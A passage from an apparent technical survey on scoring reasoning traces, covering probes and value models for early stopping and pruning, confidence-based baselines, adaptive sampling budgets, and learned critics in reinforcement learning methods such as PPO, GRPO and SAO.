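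If the current answer has an 85% chance of being correct after 6,000 tokens, and finishing the trace would raise this to 87%, the gain is 0.02. The penalty for the remaining tokens is 0.04, so the model should stop.

It should abandon a trace and start a new one when

V(prefix) − λ × tokens left < V(start) − λ × tokens in a new trace

After 2,000 tokens, finishing a prefix with value V is worth V − 0.08 and a new trace is worth 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the program should drop any prefix with a value below 0.38. Dropping a prefix with a value of 0.10 gains 0.28, but wrongly dropping one with a value of 0.70 loses 0.32.

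Another attempt is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right final answer by enough to justify the compute. If a program can check whether an answer is right, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, attempt number n adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to that chance. With p = 0.4, the first four attempts add 0.40, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.09. If an attempt must add more than 0.10 to justify its compute, this problem should get three attempts. A problem with p = 0.95 should get one, a problem with p = 0.2 four, and a problem with p = 0.05 none. The largest budgets should therefore go to problems that are hard but that the model still has a reasonable chance of solving.

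### Ending a trace once its answer is settled

Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then keep checking it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could detect when a model has reached the right answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token.

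The researchers split traces into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". Another language model found the intermediate answer in each chunk and marked it right or wrong. The probe learned to predict this mark from the activations at the chunk's last token, using at most 1,000 training problems per dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH problems, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 84% of the time. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between the two across bands of predictions) of 0.03.

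The program then took the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, it used about 24% fewer tokens and solved 88.2% of the problems, compared with 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of chunks was up to five percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens, so the probe was adapting the stopping point to each trace.

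A threshold on the current chance of a correct answer still ignores what further reasoning would achieve. Two prefixes might each have a 10% chance of giving the right answer now, but one may be a few lines from the solution while the other is repeating itself. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri et al., 2026) proves that a fixed threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the best stopping rule in such cases, even when every current chance is known exactly. Its method instead learns when to stop from the tradeoff between accuracy and length.

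To get training labels, they had a frozen policy write traces for about 40,000 mathematics problems. After each paragraph, a program ended the reasoning and opened an answer box, so that the policy had to answer without reasoning further. The program graded this answer and gave stopping at paragraph i the reward

rᵢ = Aᵢ − λLᵢ

where Aᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Lᵢ is the number of tokens so far. If three paragraphs of 1,000 tokens each lead to a wrong answer, a right answer and the same right answer, the rewards with λ = 0.00001 are −0.01, 0.98 and 0.97. The best place to stop is after the second paragraph.

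The stopping model reads the policy's activations and returns a probability πᵢ of stopping after each paragraph. Training maximises the expected reward

Σᵢ (1 − π₁) × … × (1 − πᵢ₋₁) × πᵢ × rᵢ

Every rᵢ is already known, so training needs no new traces. When trained from scratch with a small λ, the stopping model got stuck never stopping, so Ehab and colleagues started with a larger λ and lowered it in stages. The stopping model consists of one new layer and separately fine-tuned copies of the policy's last two layers.

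The table compares it with a correctness probe of the same design, each at the setting with its best combined score for accuracy and length. DRPO-7B is a version of the first policy that its developers had already trained to reason briefly.

| Policy | Problems | Full traces: accuracy (%) | Probe: accuracy (%) | Probe: tokens saved (%) | OS-Pruner: accuracy (%) | OS-Pruner: tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
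| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | GSM8K | 88.7 | 87.5 | 41 | 88.0 | 59 |
| | MATH | 77.4 | 76.9 | 33 | 78.1 | 61 |
| | AIME | 48.0 | 47.9 | 0 | 47.1 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | GSM8K | 93.4 | 92.4 | 15 | 92.7 | 20 |
| | MATH | 92.3 | 92.0 | 6 | 89.4 | 35 |
| | AIME | 67.5 | 67.4 | 1 | 66.0 | 6 |
| DRPO-7B | GSM8K | 91.5 | 90.5 | 15 | 91.0 | 19 |
| | MATH | 85.6 | 85.8 | 8 | 85.7 | 26 |
| | AIME | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0 | 36.9 | 54 |

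The savings are large on easy problems with the wordiest policy. On AIME, there are almost no savings for two of the policies, and the savings for DRPO-7B come with a 7.5-point drop in accuracy. With GPT-OSS, a competing method that uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model as the judge did about as well on average, with 82.9% accuracy and 2,181 tokens compared with 82.7% and 2,189 tokens.

The first policy sometimes ends its reasoning before it has an answer and works out the rest in the answer section. The answer box prevents this, so the policy's 77.4% on MATH is lower than its normal accuracy, and this weaker baseline is the one against which stopping early appears to cause no loss. When Ehab and colleagues removed the box, both 7-billion-parameter policies often resumed reasoning after the program had stopped them, so the program had less control over length. The results for GPT-OSS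 still held without the box.

Other methods from 2026 define a settled answer differently. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains its classifier to detect whether the model's final answer has already appeared. Such a detector can end a trace that has settled on a wrong answer, whereas a correctness probe would let it continue. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reads the answer from the activations. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. But in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a probe trained on MATH saved only 6% of the tokens on logic puzzles, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

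Simple stopping rules need no training. One ends the trace when the policy gives a trial answer with high confidence, and another ends it when several trial answers in a row agree. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied both to finished traces from five models on five benchmarks. The trial answer was wrong at 44% of the stops triggered by confidence and 64% of those triggered by agreement. These figures overstate the harm from stopping early, because some of the traces would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that stopping based on confidence at a single step is very sensitive to the threshold, while combining evidence from several steps kept accuracy nearly constant across a wide range of thresholds.

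### Dropping a trace that looks lost

Dropping a trace wastes the tokens already written, so a weak scorer can make reasoning less efficient. Suppose 40 of 100 traces from the earlier example would be correct at their full 10,000 tokens, and the scorer checks all 100 after 2,000 tokens.

| Method | Correct traces finished | Total tokens | Tokens per correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish everything | 40 | 1,000,000 | 25,000 |
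| Drop half at random | 20 | 600,000 | 30,000 |
| Drop 60% of the bad traces and 20% of the good | 32 | 648,000 | 20,250 |
| Drop 60% of the bad traces and none of the good | 40 | 712,000 | 17,800 |

Random dropping cuts token use by 40% but increases the number of tokens used per correct trace. The scorer in the third row reduces that number by 19%, and would have reduced it by 29% if it had not dropped any traces that would have reached a correct answer.

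*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of this idea on general instructions to a chat assistant. The program started far more responses than a GPU had memory to finish. Whenever memory was about to run out, a reward model scored the partial responses and the program deleted the lowest-scoring fraction. On one GPU, this method reached reward scores that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. The same reward model chose the responses and measured the result, but a separate judge, GPT-4-Turbo, also preferred the method's responses to those from best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons on average. It preferred best-of-3,840 to the same baseline in 63%. The experiments did not test whether the scores can be used to identify a failing proof or calculation. The reward model was trained on complete responses, and Sun and colleagues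 suggest that one trained as a value function would be better suited to scoring partial ones.

In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) built such a value model for reasoning, called STOP. They estimated the value of each training prefix from 32 rollouts. STOP appends a few learned tokens to a prefix and uses a small set of extra weights that act only on those tokens. It reuses the activations the policy has already computed, so a check takes 0.20 seconds, compared with 1.13 seconds for a separate judge that must reread the prefix.

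In the main test, the policy generated 64 prefixes of 2,048 tokens each and completed only the eight with the highest scores. The table shows the average accuracy of single traces.

| Policy and problems | All 64 traces (%) | Eight kept by separate judge (%) | Eight kept by token confidence (%) | Eight kept by STOP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 30.1 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 37.9 |
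| GPT-OSS, 20 billion, AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 75.4 |

STOP used 74% fewer tokens in the first row, but dropping 56 of the 64 prefixes at random would have saved about 73%, so the evidence for the scorer is that the traces it keeps are more accurate. A majority vote over those eight traces could still be less accurate than one over all 64, so Bi and colleagues also compared votes at equal token budgets, finishing half the prefixes. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS improved from 84% to nearly 90%, which is about two problems out of 30. In a competition with 50 problems, one GPU and a five-hour limit that included the scorer's running time, two versions of STOP scored 42 and 43, compared with 39 without dropping.

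In one test on AIME 2024, the traces kept by a linear classifier on the unmodified activations averaged 31.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for those kept by STOP. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had found that linear probes were often good enough, but their probes judged answers the model had already written, which is easier than predicting success from the first 2,048 tokens.

Researchers have also tried to predict success for agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a scorer that ends a run if it predicts success or failure with at least 90% confidence. On two agent benchmarks, it stopped 45% and 37% of runs early and saved 20% and 16% of all steps. Its predictions were right for 84% and 90% of the stopped runs, so it was overconfident on the first benchmark. Ending a run that looks successful leaves the task unfinished, so it saves useful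 effort when testing an agent, but someone who wants the work done benefits only from stopping the predicted failures.

### The baseline without a trained scorer

The policy's own next-token probabilities already give a rough measure of its certainty. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, turned this into a method called DeepConf, which requires no training. They define the confidence at a token as

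C = −(1/k) Σ log P(j)

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. The formula gives a high value when one token dominates, because the logarithms of the others' tiny probabilities are large and negative. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31.

DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. For each problem, the policy first writes 16 complete traces, and DeepConf records the lowest window average in each. The stricter version sets a threshold that only the top 10% of these traces meet. DeepConf then ends any new trace as soon as a window average falls below the threshold. Finished traces vote in proportion to their confidence, and sampling stops when one answer holds 95% of the vote or there are 512 traces.

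DeepConf scored 86.4% on AIME 2025 with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek policy, compared with 82.3% for majority voting over 512 traces, and used 69% fewer tokens. Some of the saving comes from stopping when the votes agree, which needs no confidence score. At equal accuracy, DeepConf saved an average of 63% of tokens with this policy over four contests. The method fails when a policy assigns high confidence to wrong answers. In a test on finished traces, keeping only the most confident 10% lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%.

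A learned score is worth training only if it beats this baseline. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Hidden States as Early Signals*. Their scorer, STEP, is a two-layer network that takes the policy's activations at the end of each paragraph as input. They trained it on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces per policy, labeling every step by whether its trace's final answer was correct. When the GPU's memory fills up, the program drops the trace with the lowest average score. The table averages their results over three policies and five groups of problems in mathematics, science, code and logic, with up to 64 traces per problem.

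| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem | Time per problem (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 67.5 | 965,000 | 1,122 |
| DeepConf | 67.8 | 547,000 | 821 |
| STEP | 69.3 | 630,000 | 479 |

STEP was more accurate than DeepConf in 13 of the 15 combinations, but DeepConf used fewer tokens in 13. The learned score added 1.5 points of accuracy but used 15% more tokens. STEP was still much faster, mainly because of when it dropped traces. In one test, traces under majority voting spent about 40% of the time waiting for memory, and STEP eliminated this wait. A program could use confidence to decide which traces to drop at the same moments, so the difference in speed is weak evidence for the learned score.

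The clearest evidence for STEP's scorer comes from comparing voting methods on the same finished traces. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on HMMT 2025, majority voting reached 65.0%, weighting votes with Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.5%, and weighting them with STEP's scorer reached 71.7%. STEP's scorer, a tiny network, was trained on this policy's own traces from earlier HMMT problems, while the PRM was trained on other models' solutions.

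### Setting the number of attempts

Choosing a budget in advance requires a score that is accurate as a probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed to get at least one right answer with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For C = 0.99 and p = 0.4, this gives ten attempts. If a PRM overestimates p as 0.9, the formula gives two, and the real chance that either is right is only 64%.

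Park and colleagues found that PRMs often make this kind of error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' PRM had a calibration error of 0.51 when it scored a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME problems. To correct the error, Park and colleagues used rollouts to measure success rates from many prefixes of solutions to 500 MATH problems, then fine-tuned the PRM to predict a range for the success rate instead of one number. The low end of this range is the 10% quantile, which the true rate should exceed nine times out of ten. Training for this quantile penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate.

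This reduced the calibration error on AIME to 0.07. However, a scorer can get a small error by always predicting the average success rate, which doesn't tell problems apart, so the effect on budgets is a better test. With the original scores, the formula chose about one attempt for every MATH problem, which lost the benefit of sampling. The table shows the results with the low-end estimates and a maximum of 64 attempts.

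| Policy | Problems | One trace (%) | Best-of-64 (%) | Adaptive budget (%) | Share of the 64 attempts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | MATH | 22.6 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 64% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | MATH | 79.9 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | MATH | 75.6 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | AIME | 14.1 | 26.7 | 18.0 | 96% |

On MATH, the adaptive budget saved between a third and three-quarters of the attempts and lost 0.7 to 1.7 points. A smaller fixed budget would probably achieve some of that saving, although the adaptive method did give the easiest level about a quarter as many attempts as the hardest. On AIME, it saved almost no attempts, and the score fell from 26.7% to 18.0%. That drop is about five problems out of 60 and may be mostly chance.

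The formula gives the hardest problems the maximum budget because it is designed to reach a fixed chance of success regardless of the compute required. Under the cost rule from the start of this section, many of those problems would not be worth attempting. Park and colleagues mention answering "I don't know" or passing the problem to a stronger model as alternatives.

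## Learned critics in reinforcement learning

Developers use a critic only to train the policy and then discard it, whereas the search and stopping methods leave the policy unchanged and use a score while it answers. The critic therefore adds no computation to answering, but it might reduce the number of traces needed for training.

In policy-gradient training, the policy writes a trace, a program grades the answer, and an update makes each token in the trace more or less likely:

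update = Σₜ (R − b) × ∇ log π(tokenₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prefix before token t, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make the token more likely. The update makes the trace's tokens more likely if R is above the baseline b and less likely if R is below it. The baseline may depend on the prefix but not on the next token. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so raising some must lower others.

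The baseline does change the noise. Suppose the policy solves a problem 90% of the time. With no baseline, successful traces have weight 1 and failures have weight 0, so most updates strongly reinforce whatever the policy wrote. With a baseline of 0.9, successes have weight 0.1 and failures have weight −0.9. The average squared weight, a rough measure of the noise, falls from 0.90 to 0.09. If the policy solves the problem only 10% of the time, a baseline of 0.1 lowers it only from 0.10 to 0.09. The value V(s) is a natural baseline, and R − V(s) is then a noisy estimate of the advantage.

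### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic to estimate the value of the prefix before every token. After each batch of traces, it adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Once a token's probability has changed by a set percentage, often 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the policy update.

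The critic is typically a full-sized language model with a new output layer, which doubles the memory needed for training, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids this expense by comparing several traces for the same problem. Every token in trace i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

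If two of eight traces are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Tokens in the right traces get an advantage of +1.73, and tokens in the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. The variant Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

Critics are standard in most of reinforcement learning, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes critic-free methods such as GRPO as the default for language models. The drawbacks of these methods are that the policy has to generate several traces per problem and that every token in a trace gets the same credit.

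### Dividing the credit within a trace

A critic can divide the credit more finely. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference error, which compares the estimated values before and after a token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The discount γ is usually 1 for language models. The reward rₜ is zero until the last token, where it equals R and no further value remains to be added. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the errors from token t to the end of the trace, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each token:

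Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the immediate change in value counts. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave R − V(sₜ).

The table applies this to the pen problem from the opening section, treating each step as a single action and assuming an exact critic. The last column shows the credit, not divided by the standard deviation, from a group in which 60% of traces are right.

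| Step | Value before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 0.60 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 2. Rounds up to 13 boxes | 0.60 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 3. Makes the arithmetic slip | 0.85 | −0.55 | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| 4. Corrects the slip | 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.40 |

The group method rewards the slip as much as the correction because the trace ended well. With λ = 1, the slip also gets a reward in this trace, though a smaller one, but its average over many traces is −0.55, because the 30% of traces that succeed after the slip give it +0.15 and the 70% that fail give it −0.85. With λ = 0, the slip gets −0.55 from a single trace.

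That speed depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic missed the slip and still gave the prefix 0.85, then with λ = 0 the slip would get zero credit in every trace, however many the policy wrote. With λ = 1, the average would still be −0.55. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Li²SAO* that, in general, a critic's errors do not bias the average update on fresh traces when λ = 1, but with a smaller λ, errors in later values distort the credit for earlier tokens. With a poor critic, avoiding this bias by setting λ = 1 makes the updates noisier.

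### The case against critics, and Sutskever's reply

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared a PPO critic's estimates with success rates from many rollouts. It also tested whether the critic could pick the best of several possible next steps, and the critic barely beat random guessing. PPO still improved the policies. This is possible because a critic can be useless for ranking steps and still provide a tolerable baseline.

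They dropped the critic and instead estimated each prefix's value from fresh rollouts during training, much as *Math-Shepherd* does for its Monte Carlo labels. This method beat PPO on school and competition mathematics and took less total time, even though each update was slower. However, the solutions were short, and the compute needed for so many rollouts would be hard to justify for traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

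Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, argued for value functions on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in November 2025. He said that a policy trained only on final rewards learns nothing until it finishes an attempt. If an approach looks hopeless after a thousand steps, a value function could provide a training signal then, before the policy reaches an answer. When the host brought up the difficulties with intermediate scores described in DeepSeek-R1's report, Sutskever replied that this showed too little faith in deep learning. He also granted that anything a value function can do is possible without one, only more slowly, so his claim is about efficiency.

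In GAE, δ is large and negative when the approach starts to look hopeless. In the advantage estimate for the token a thousand places earlier, this δ has a weight of λ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.37 for λ = 0.999 but 0.00004 for λ = 0.99. The argument also assumes that the critic's estimate falls when the approach fails, and Kazemnejad and colleagues had found this ability missing. Sutskever made his prediction without an experiment, and most of the relevant experiments came later.

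### Repairing the critic

Two methods from 2025 had already addressed the problem of long traces. VC-PPO, as Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, describe it, trains the critic before the policy starts to change and uses separate values of λ for the two networks. The critic learns from final rewards alone (λ = 1), while the policy can use a smaller λ to reduce noise. VAPO added a λ that depends on the length L of the trace:

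λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

With α = 1.5, the final reward keeps about half its weight at the first token whether the trace has 1,000 tokens or 100,000.

Qi and colleagues tested for remaining faults by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound method should reach a training reward of nearly 100% on these problems, but standard PPO collapsed for several reasons. One was that the critic's output was unbounded, and it predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Another was the common practice of rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. When the policy has almost nothing left to learn, the true advantages are tiny, and rescaling turns their noise into large updates.

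They also found a fault in the way developers check critics. The usual measure is explained variance,

1 − variance of (R − V) / variance of R

which is 0 for a critic that always gives the same number and negative for a worse one. Even an exact critic stays below 1 while the outcome is open. With λ below 1 in the critic's own training, the target that stands in for R includes the critic's earlier predictions. The measured figure then rose close to 1 while training remained unstable, since the critic was largely predicting itself.

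With these faults fixed, training with a critic and one trace per problem matched or beat Dr. GRPO with 16 traces per problem, at the same total number of traces. The tests included two 30-billion-parameter models. Qi and colleagues also let the critic see the reference answer, which is harmless because the policy never sees it. This sped up learning on 40,000 problems but made overfitting start earlier on the small set. They acknowledge that matching the number of traces does not account for the critic's computation and memory.

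Traces that hit the length limit cause a different kind of failure. Developers often exclude them from training because the reward reflects an unfinished answer. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the critic is not trained on them either, it learns the average reward of finished traces. In a simplified setting, the policy then maximises its success rate among finished traces only. Suppose a policy finishes half its traces and gets 80% of those right, so it solves 40% of problems. If it shifts to finishing 30% and getting 90% of those right, its success rate among finished traces rises, but it solves only 27% of problems. In the paper's coding experiment, the share of unfinished traces climbed towards 100%.

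Their version of PPO keeps unfinished traces in the critic's training, gives less weight to problems with very noisy rewards, and updates the critic in smaller batches. Its best scores were 1.5 to 3.7 points higher than standard PPO's on coding, mathematics and search tasks. In three repeated runs on the coding task, it never collapsed, while a version that only kept the unfinished traces collapsed twice. All of the competing methods also used critics, so these results compare ways to train a critic but don't show whether using one helps.

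Critics can also be far from useful at first. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a computer terminal, reports an explained variance of −39 in exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. Doubling the critic's learning rate, from 10 to 20 times the policy's, raised the explained variance to +0.11.

V0 avoids training a critic alongside the policy. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a frozen, general-purpose value model that predicts success before the policy has written anything. A successor, V0.5, combines this prediction with a few actual traces. Such a model can replace the group mean as a baseline and avoid generating the extra traces that the mean requires. But it estimates only V(start), so it cannot distinguish the slip in the pen problem from the correction.

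### SAO: a critic and one trace per problem

The strongest published case for a learned critic comes from agents, whose traces vary greatly in length. Many developers train these agents asynchronously, so the policy keeps changing while some traces are still in progress. GRPO works poorly in this setting because a finished trace has to wait for the slowest one in its group, and by then the policy may have changed several times since it generated the finished trace.

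Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the groups. Their method, SAO, samples one trace per problem and uses it as soon as it is complete. With no group mean available, the baseline has to come from a critic, and most of the method consists of ways to make that critic good enough:

- The critic gets two updates for every update of the policy, so that its estimates keep up with the policy's changing abilities.
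- Its attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, stay frozen. Only the expert layers, which process each token separately, continue to learn. Training the attention layers had produced large, unstable gradients.
- It trains on a large collection of traces before reinforcement learning starts.
- The temporal-difference error skips text that the agent did not write, such as the output of a program. It links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next.

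SAO also has a stricter clipping rule for stale traces. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated it, and in the mathematics experiments it ignored any token whose ratio fell outside 0.7 to 6.

The main experiments used versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. In the mathematics tests, the policy could run Python code. Every batch had 128 traces, drawn from 128 problems for SAO and 16 for GRPO.

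| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) | HMMT, November 2025 (%) | IMOAnswerBench (%) | SWE-Bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | not reported |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

SAO beat GRPO on all five tests when both used the same clipping, by about four points in mathematics and 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs on which the policy had started at 23.0%. The new clipping had a larger effect than the critic, adding 8 to 16 points to ordinary GRPO in mathematics, partly because ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates.

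The critic's lead on each test is small in absolute terms. On AIME 2025 it is about one problem out of 30, averaged over 16 attempts, and on SWE-Bench Verified it is 14 tasks. The repeated attempts also do not show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the policy again. The agreement across five tests is stronger evidence than any single result. The lead appeared only after about 400 updates, so a shorter experiment would have shown no difference.

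Hou and colleagues then changed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All of the critic's layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, without SAO's clipping | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| No critic; average of the last eight rewards on the same problem | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Every change lowered the scores, but by different amounts. Freezing the attention layers added 6.7 points on one test and 0.3 on the other, which suggests that chance affected both figures a fair amount. VAPO's training collapsed after about 90 updates. In a separate comparison after 400 updates, a critic that assigned a value to every token scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, while two versions that assigned one value to each of the agent's turns scored 85.8% and 87.3%.

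The last row is weaker evidence for the critic than it looks, because the alternative was weak. With one trace per visit, eight rewards on the same problem take eight visits to collect, and the oldest may come from a much less capable policy. Hou and colleagues saw a similar lag in a simulated writing task where the preferred style changed during training. SAO adapted to the change faster than a baseline made from the last 128 rewards.

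They also used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model scored 74.4% on FrontierSWE, a test of software projects that take hours, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A learned critic can therefore work in the training of a very large model. How much the critic contributed is unknown, because there is no published version of GLM-5.2 trained without one.

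### Starting with an untrained critic

Hou and colleagues call value pretraining essential, but they give no figures for training without it and have not released their pretrained critic. Bai and colleagues rebuilt SAO without value pretraining. They initialized the critic as a copy of the policy and updated it ten times before they began training the policy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, once with plain text solutions and once with a Python tool that the policy could call over several turns.

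When the policy's updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on the plain solutions and −5 with the tool. The critic did no better than a constant guess until roughly update 30 on the plain solutions and update 36 with the tool. Until then, the policy was learning from advantages that consisted largely of the critic's errors.

Their remedy, Li²SAO, begins with groups of eight traces per problem. The policy learns from GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict how far each trace will score above or below its group's average. Subtracting the average stops the critic from lowering its loss just by recognising easy problems. Once the critic ranks right answers above wrong ones reliably enough, which took about 140 updates, training switches permanently to one trace per problem and GAE.

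The table gives average accuracy on three years of AIME problems and the time for 500 updates on eight GPUs. For GRPO, it shows the faster of the two ways the researchers split the GPUs between generating traces and training.

| Method | Plain, 100 updates (%) | Plain, 500 updates (%) | Plain, hours | Tool, 100 updates (%) | Tool, 500 updates (%) | Tool, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 36.4 | 51.4 | 61.8 | 39.6 |
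| SAO without pretraining | 25.2 | 61.9 | 31.8 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 35.5 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 28.9 | 52.2 | 64.6 | 33.1 |

Without pretraining, the critic hindered training early on. Training with the critic never caught up with GRPO on plain solutions, but finished slightly ahead when the model used the tool. Bai and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the traces. A tool-using trace has more credit to divide, because its single final reward covers a plan, several calls and perhaps a late mistake. Starting with an untrained critic explains less of the gap on plain solutions than it first seems to, because GRPO gained most of its lead there after update 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive.

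The hours are a rare measurement of how a critic affects total training time. Both methods with critics were faster than GRPO, even though they had a second network to train, because they didn't have to wait for complete groups of traces. The time saved comes from training on single traces, so the critic contributes to it only if single-trace training would fail without one.

Li²SAO's lead over GRPO also has more than one possible cause, since Li²SAO used SAO's clipping and GRPO did not. In further tests on SWE-Bench Verified, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 24.6% with GRPO, 25.4% with SAO without critic pretraining and 27.2% with Li²SAO. A coding-specialised version of the model reached 52.8%, 53.2% and 54.2%. Without critic pretraining, SAO's lead over GRPO therefore amounts to four tasks out of 500 for the first model and two for the coding version.

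### One trace per problem without a critic

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) kept the single traces and dropped the critic. Its baseline is the average reward of the whole batch, which usually contains 128 traces for 128 different problems. This baseline is crude. If the batch average is 0.5, a success on a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.5, whereas an exact baseline would give it 0.1. Averaged over successes and failures, the squared weight for that problem is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for an exact baseline. In return, each batch covers several times as many problems as it would with a group of traces for each problem.

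Two further rules keep training stable. The program drops a whole trace if its token probabilities have changed too much on average since the policy generated it. The loss averages over the tokens within each trace before averaging across traces, so a long failed trace counts no more than a short successful one. When the researchers switched to averaging over all tokens at once, the mean response length grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates, and 45% of responses hit the length limit.

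With both rules, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates, and its average on two years of AIME problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. A control run changed only the baseline and the allocation of traces, using 32 problems with four traces each. The two runs stayed within half a point on average over about 4,000 updates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with a Python tool, FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 60.3% for GRPO. This GRPO run lacked the other changes, so the gap can't be attributed to single traces alone.

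These results weaken one argument for SAO, that single-trace training needs a good value model to control the noise. They also show how much a critic-free method's performance depends on the details of its design. Ruan and colleagues use a stored success rate for each problem as the baseline. They raised a measure of early learning by 10.7 points just by giving each token, instead of each trace, equal weight when standardising the advantages. The critic-free version in SAO's own tests may therefore have performed poorly because of its particular design.

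Neither Hou and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues compared SAO and FlashREINFORCE directly. Both papers report AIME 2025 results for a Qwen3-30B-A3B model with Python, but the scores, 97.3% for SAO and 60.8% for FlashREINFORCE, are not comparable. SAO started from a version of the model built for long reasoning, with up to 128,000 tokens per trace, while FlashREINFORCE had long reasoning switched off and a limit of about 18,000 tokens.

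Comparing each method with its own group baseline is fairer. SAO scored about four points higher than GRPO with the same clipping, while FlashREINFORCE roughly tied with a group method that had the same loss. The tie was on plain mathematical solutions by a small model, a setting where Bai and colleagues also found little benefit from a critic. SAO's gains were on traces with many tool calls, and Hu and colleagues accept that a learned value model may assign credit better across the turns of such tasks.

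## Step scores as training rewards

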